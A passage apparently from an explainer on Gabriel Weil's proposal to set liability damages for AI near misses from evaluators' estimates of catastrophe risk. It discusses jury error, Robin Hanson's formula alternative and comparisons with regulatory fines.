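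Weil suggests estimating the chance of catastrophe from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and the chance that it would if it could. If both were 1%, the chance of catastrophe by that route would be 1 in 10,000. The sum over the routes they identified would be a lower bound, because they could miss some.

The near miss would help jurors decide which routes to examine. Weil argues that juries would therefore know more than a regulator who had to set rules before release. But he also says the award should reflect the risk as it appeared when the developer made its decision, so a jury couldn't use everything it learned from the accident. On the AXRP podcast, he acknowledged that the way a system failed could reveal something about what the developer should have known.

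He doesn't expect juries to be precise. If their mistakes are as likely to be too high as too low, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount. That holds only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $40 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $60 billion. A developer with $50 billion would pay either $20 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35 billion.

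A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed raising damages according to how many items on a list of danger signs an accident matched. Weil objected that many of the signs couldn't be judged yes or no and that the formula would track the risk only loosely. He would accept a statutory formula if researchers found one accurate enough, but told AXRP that they hadn't yet done so.

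Weil's broader defence is that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, and that regulators must also decide which precautions to require. Near-miss damages and a fine based on expected harm both need such an estimate, but the jury awarding damages makes it later and with more evidence. Choosing precautions is less of a problem for a fine that enforces one well-understood precaution. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive regime would be worth its extra $150 million even if every chance of disaster were a fifth of the stated figure, so people who disagreed fivefold about the risk could still agree to require it.
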